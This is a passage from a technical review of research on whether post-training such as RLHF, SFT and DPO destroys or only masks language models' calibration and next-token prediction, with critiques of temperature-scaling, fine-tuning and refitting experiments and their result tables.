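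This matters to anyone who acts on the probabilities. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question is below a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that triggered a search rose only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were near 0 or near 1.

They didn't try adjusting the temperature on this model, so how much that would help is unknown. The table shows that the order of the answers is informative, but they have no results for the base model, whose order might have been better.

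### Prompting

Prompting should be a good test of whether the ability is lost or masked, since it doesn't change the weights. Worked examples in the prompt barely improved the tuned models' calibration, and He et al. conclude that post-training "destroys" the base model's calibrated distribution and that examples can't restore it.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but "destroys" is too strong. The paper's temperature method improved Llama-2-Chat 70B's calibration on every task, so much of the distribution must have survived, even though prompting couldn't recover it. Worked examples mainly affect the format, which a tuned model has already learned, so there is little reason to expect them to undo a sharpening of its answer probabilities.

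### What exam questions leave out

Nearly all of these repairs were tested on questions with listed options. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* shows how much listed options help even a base model. When the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the new option, and 20 worked examples didn't remove the bias.

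A model choosing among concrete options only has to compare them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each of the others is correct. The paper therefore also tests whether models can judge a single proposed answer as true or false. The largest base model was well calibrated on this too, except that it was overconfident for probabilities near 0 and 1. The paper's temperature results for the RLHF model don't show whether that model kept this ability.

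Next-token prediction is even harder, because a model must divide its probability among tens of thousands of tokens and the text doesn't list the plausible ones. The temperature that suits an exam answer may also be wrong for ordinary prose, where the tuned model is much less certain.

### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues applied their method of grouping sampled answers by meaning to questions without listed options, sampling 50 responses to each at a temperature of 1. Their more than 650 experiments covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even below a billion parameters, whereas many tuned models were overconfident.

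They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only SFT were fairly well calibrated, but a version with SFT and then DPO was not. In He and colleagues' results on exams, however, SFT alone made Vicuna overconfident. The two models were trained on different examples and tested on different kinds of question, so SFT may harm one kind of calibration but not another.

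One of their theorems bears directly on whether calibration can be lost. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its most likely answer, and let $\tau$ be a function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. Now reweight the responses $z$:

$$\tilde p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbb{1}[z\text{ gives the most likely answer}]}$$

The indicator is 1 for every wording of the most likely answer and 0 for other responses. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of $\tau$ would lower its loss. For example, if a model is right on only 80% of the questions where its confidence is 0.9, a $\tau$ of −0.81 at that confidence level lowers its confidence to 0.8.

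A simple rule can therefore always correct miscalibration, so miscalibration alone can never show that a model has lost knowledge. But such a rule can't separate two questions on which the model has the same confidence but different chances of being right. Whether the ability is lost depends on whether the model still assigns different probabilities to answers that have different chances of being right.

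Sampling may miss a distinction that the token probabilities still contain. If a tuned model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.999 and its answer to another 0.99999, each answer will usually appear in all 50 samples for its question. The measured confidence is 100% for both, so no function of it can separate them. The BoolQ results suggest that differences this small can still carry a lot of information.

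When Nakkiran and colleagues asked base models to work through mathematics problems step by step, the models became underconfident, although the same models were calibrated when they answered immediately. On school mathematics, the most common final answer after reasoning was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples. A researcher who compared a base model's direct answers with a chatbot's reasoned ones would therefore attribute to training a difference that a prompt can produce.

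### Fine-tuning on labelled answers

Fine-tuning can lower ECE further than a temperature. Xiao and colleagues took four open models after post-training and fine-tuned them on the correct letters for 3,000 exam questions, in five passes. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, though in its basic form the loss is simply that of SFT. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that they left out of the training data. The table gives the ECE of the model's chosen answers:

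| Model | Test | Before | One temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | same datasets | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | same datasets | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | same datasets | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | same datasets | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
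| OLMo 2 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the same datasets, a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error, while fine-tuning reduced it to between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points. The temperature did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the models on ARC-Challenge. It also did better for all four models on these datasets when Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over all the answer letters instead of measuring it only for the chosen one. A good part of the improvement can therefore be achieved by adjusting only the temperature.

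Fine-tuning also raised accuracy, in Vicuna's case from 52% to 62% on ARC-Challenge, so it did more than correct the confidence of existing answers. The main results don't include a base model with the same fine-tuning or a test of whether 30 examples would have worked nearly as well as 3,000. Without those controls, it is unclear whether the method uncovered the old calibration or trained a new one. The ARC-Challenge results help a little, but ARC-Challenge is another multiple-choice exam, and one of the training datasets also consists of science questions.

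These models are also weak evidence about RLHF in particular. Three of them were trained with DPO. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers used only SFT.

### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues explain that a model can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy if its accuracy is below a threshold, which is the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. They call this the calibratable regime. Above the threshold, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error must remain. If the threshold were 60%, a well-trained model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.10, twice its distance from the threshold.

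They find that models that have just finished preference training are usually in the calibratable regime. To push a model out of it, they added the text of the questions to the training loss. The Tulu model's accuracy on the same datasets then rose from 62% to 83%. However, its ECE fell only to 0.090, even with an extra penalty on calibration error, compared with 0.024 under the basic method.

The threshold is of limited use, partly because nobody knows its value for any real model, as the paper acknowledges. A model that is right 83% of the time could also have an ECE of zero on its chosen answers by giving each one a confidence of 0.83. The remaining error of 0.090 is therefore a result of this kind of fine-tuning, and is weak evidence of what is possible at that accuracy. A "calibratable" model also may not have kept its original calibration, since it could have learned to be calibrated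 from the 3,000 answers.

### SFT after reinforcement learning

Xie and colleagues propose a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning as a routine repair. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 35,000 examples from the training sets of the benchmarks they tested, and ran GRPO and DPO on the same data for comparison. For classification tasks, they measured confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model answered and then said whether its answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

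| Average over seven tests | Before | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. When there are only two options, changing the temperature keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't change AUROC. On GSM8K, where the confidence comes from a yes-or-no question, SFT raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90, which suggests that the model learned something new. That isn't surprising, since the training data included right and wrong solutions with the same yes-or-no question.

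The comparison with GRPO and DPO is a useful control because it shows that exposure to the data isn't enough and that the training objective matters. But the experiment has no temperature baseline, no base model with the same SFT, and no test on a task outside the training data. Xie and colleagues describe the result as restoring calibration, although it doesn't show how well calibrated Qwen's base model was.

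The same experiment shows that a repair can do harm. Training on GSM8K's own written solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%, apparently because these didn't disturb its way of reasoning.

### The case for each claim on calibration

For multiple-choice answers, there is much better evidence that the predictive ability is masked than that it is lost. Fitting one number per model or per task removes a large part of the calibration error, and ranking Qwen's near-certain answers by confidence is still useful. Post-training doesn't always cause miscalibration. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GLM-4-9B had an ECE below 0.04 on three of the four classification tasks without any correction, and Xiao and colleagues chose not to use the official Llama-3.1-8B chat model partly because it was already decently calibrated.

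The argument that the predictive ability is lost rests on the calibration error that remains after temperature scaling, which was about half of the original error in Xiao and colleagues' tests on the same datasets. Some of this remaining error may reflect real damage to the model's ability to tell hard questions from easy ones, but some must come from using a single temperature for three datasets that may need different ones, as He and colleagues' tasks did. Comparing the AUROC of a base model with that of its tuned version would help to separate these two causes.

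For open-ended answers, the damage is well documented but the repairs are mostly untested.

### Refitting a chatbot on ordinary text

For pretraining loss, the most direct evidence is an experiment by Li and colleagues to find out whether the RLHF models' weights still held the ability to predict next tokens but the output layers didn't use it. They continued pretraining the base and RLHF models whose perplexity they had compared, using the training portions of the same corpora. Afterwards, the RLHF models were still consistently worse than the base models, even on instructions and conversations with assistants.

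Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that the ability is at least not trivial to recover. They gave the base models the same extra training, a control that the calibration studies lack. The experiment rules out the simplest form of masking, in which a little training on the right kind of text would remove the difference.

The remaining gap doesn't show that the ability is lost, because the base model also improved during the extra training. Suppose the base model's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.90, while the RLHF model's falls from 2.20 to 1.95. The RLHF model is still behind, but it now predicts the text better than the base model originally did. Li and colleagues plot the final perplexities but give no learning curve or token count, so we can't calculate $R$.

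In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on activations from the 28th of 32 layers in the base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 7B, to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. Probes on the base model predicted the RLHF model's text better than probes on the RLHF model predicted the base model's text. The researchers suggest that the RLHF model may contain only a subset of the base model's information. But the RLHF model's text is much easier for any model to predict, so the difference could arise even if RLHF removed no information. A fairer test would compare how well the two models' activations predict the same text.

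### The case for each claim on pretraining loss

The evidence that RLHF removes an ability rather than masking it is stronger for prediction than for calibration. On LAMBADA, the RLHF models ranked more wrong words above the right one, and adjusting the temperature can't fix that because it doesn't change the ranking. Kuribayashi and colleagues' conclusions about reading times also held when the tuned models were told to predict the next word. Together with the refitting experiment, these results make it unlikely that overconfidence alone explains the rise in loss.

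Even if RLHF changes how a model ranks words, the predictive ability may only be masked. For example, RLHF might add a fixed amount to the log-odds of certain phrases. The model would then rank words wrongly until someone subtracted that amount, but learning the correction might take only a small amount of text. RLHF also took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain the largest InstructGPT model. Such a short run probably did not erase most of what the model knew about ordinary text, although overwriting knowledge can take much less computation than learning it.

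InstructGPT's pretraining mix prevents damage during training but was not tested as a way to repair it afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the predictive ability is lost or masked. For now, the rise in loss seems to go beyond simple sharpening, and we don't know whether it can be reversed with little compute.

Pythia would be a good model for testing whether the predictive ability is lost or masked, because its pretraining checkpoints are public and *More RLHF, More Trust?* has already trained one version with SFT and PPO. A researcher could find the pretraining checkpoint with the same loss as the PPO model, continue training the PPO model on the Pile, and compare how many tokens the two need to reach the original base model's loss.
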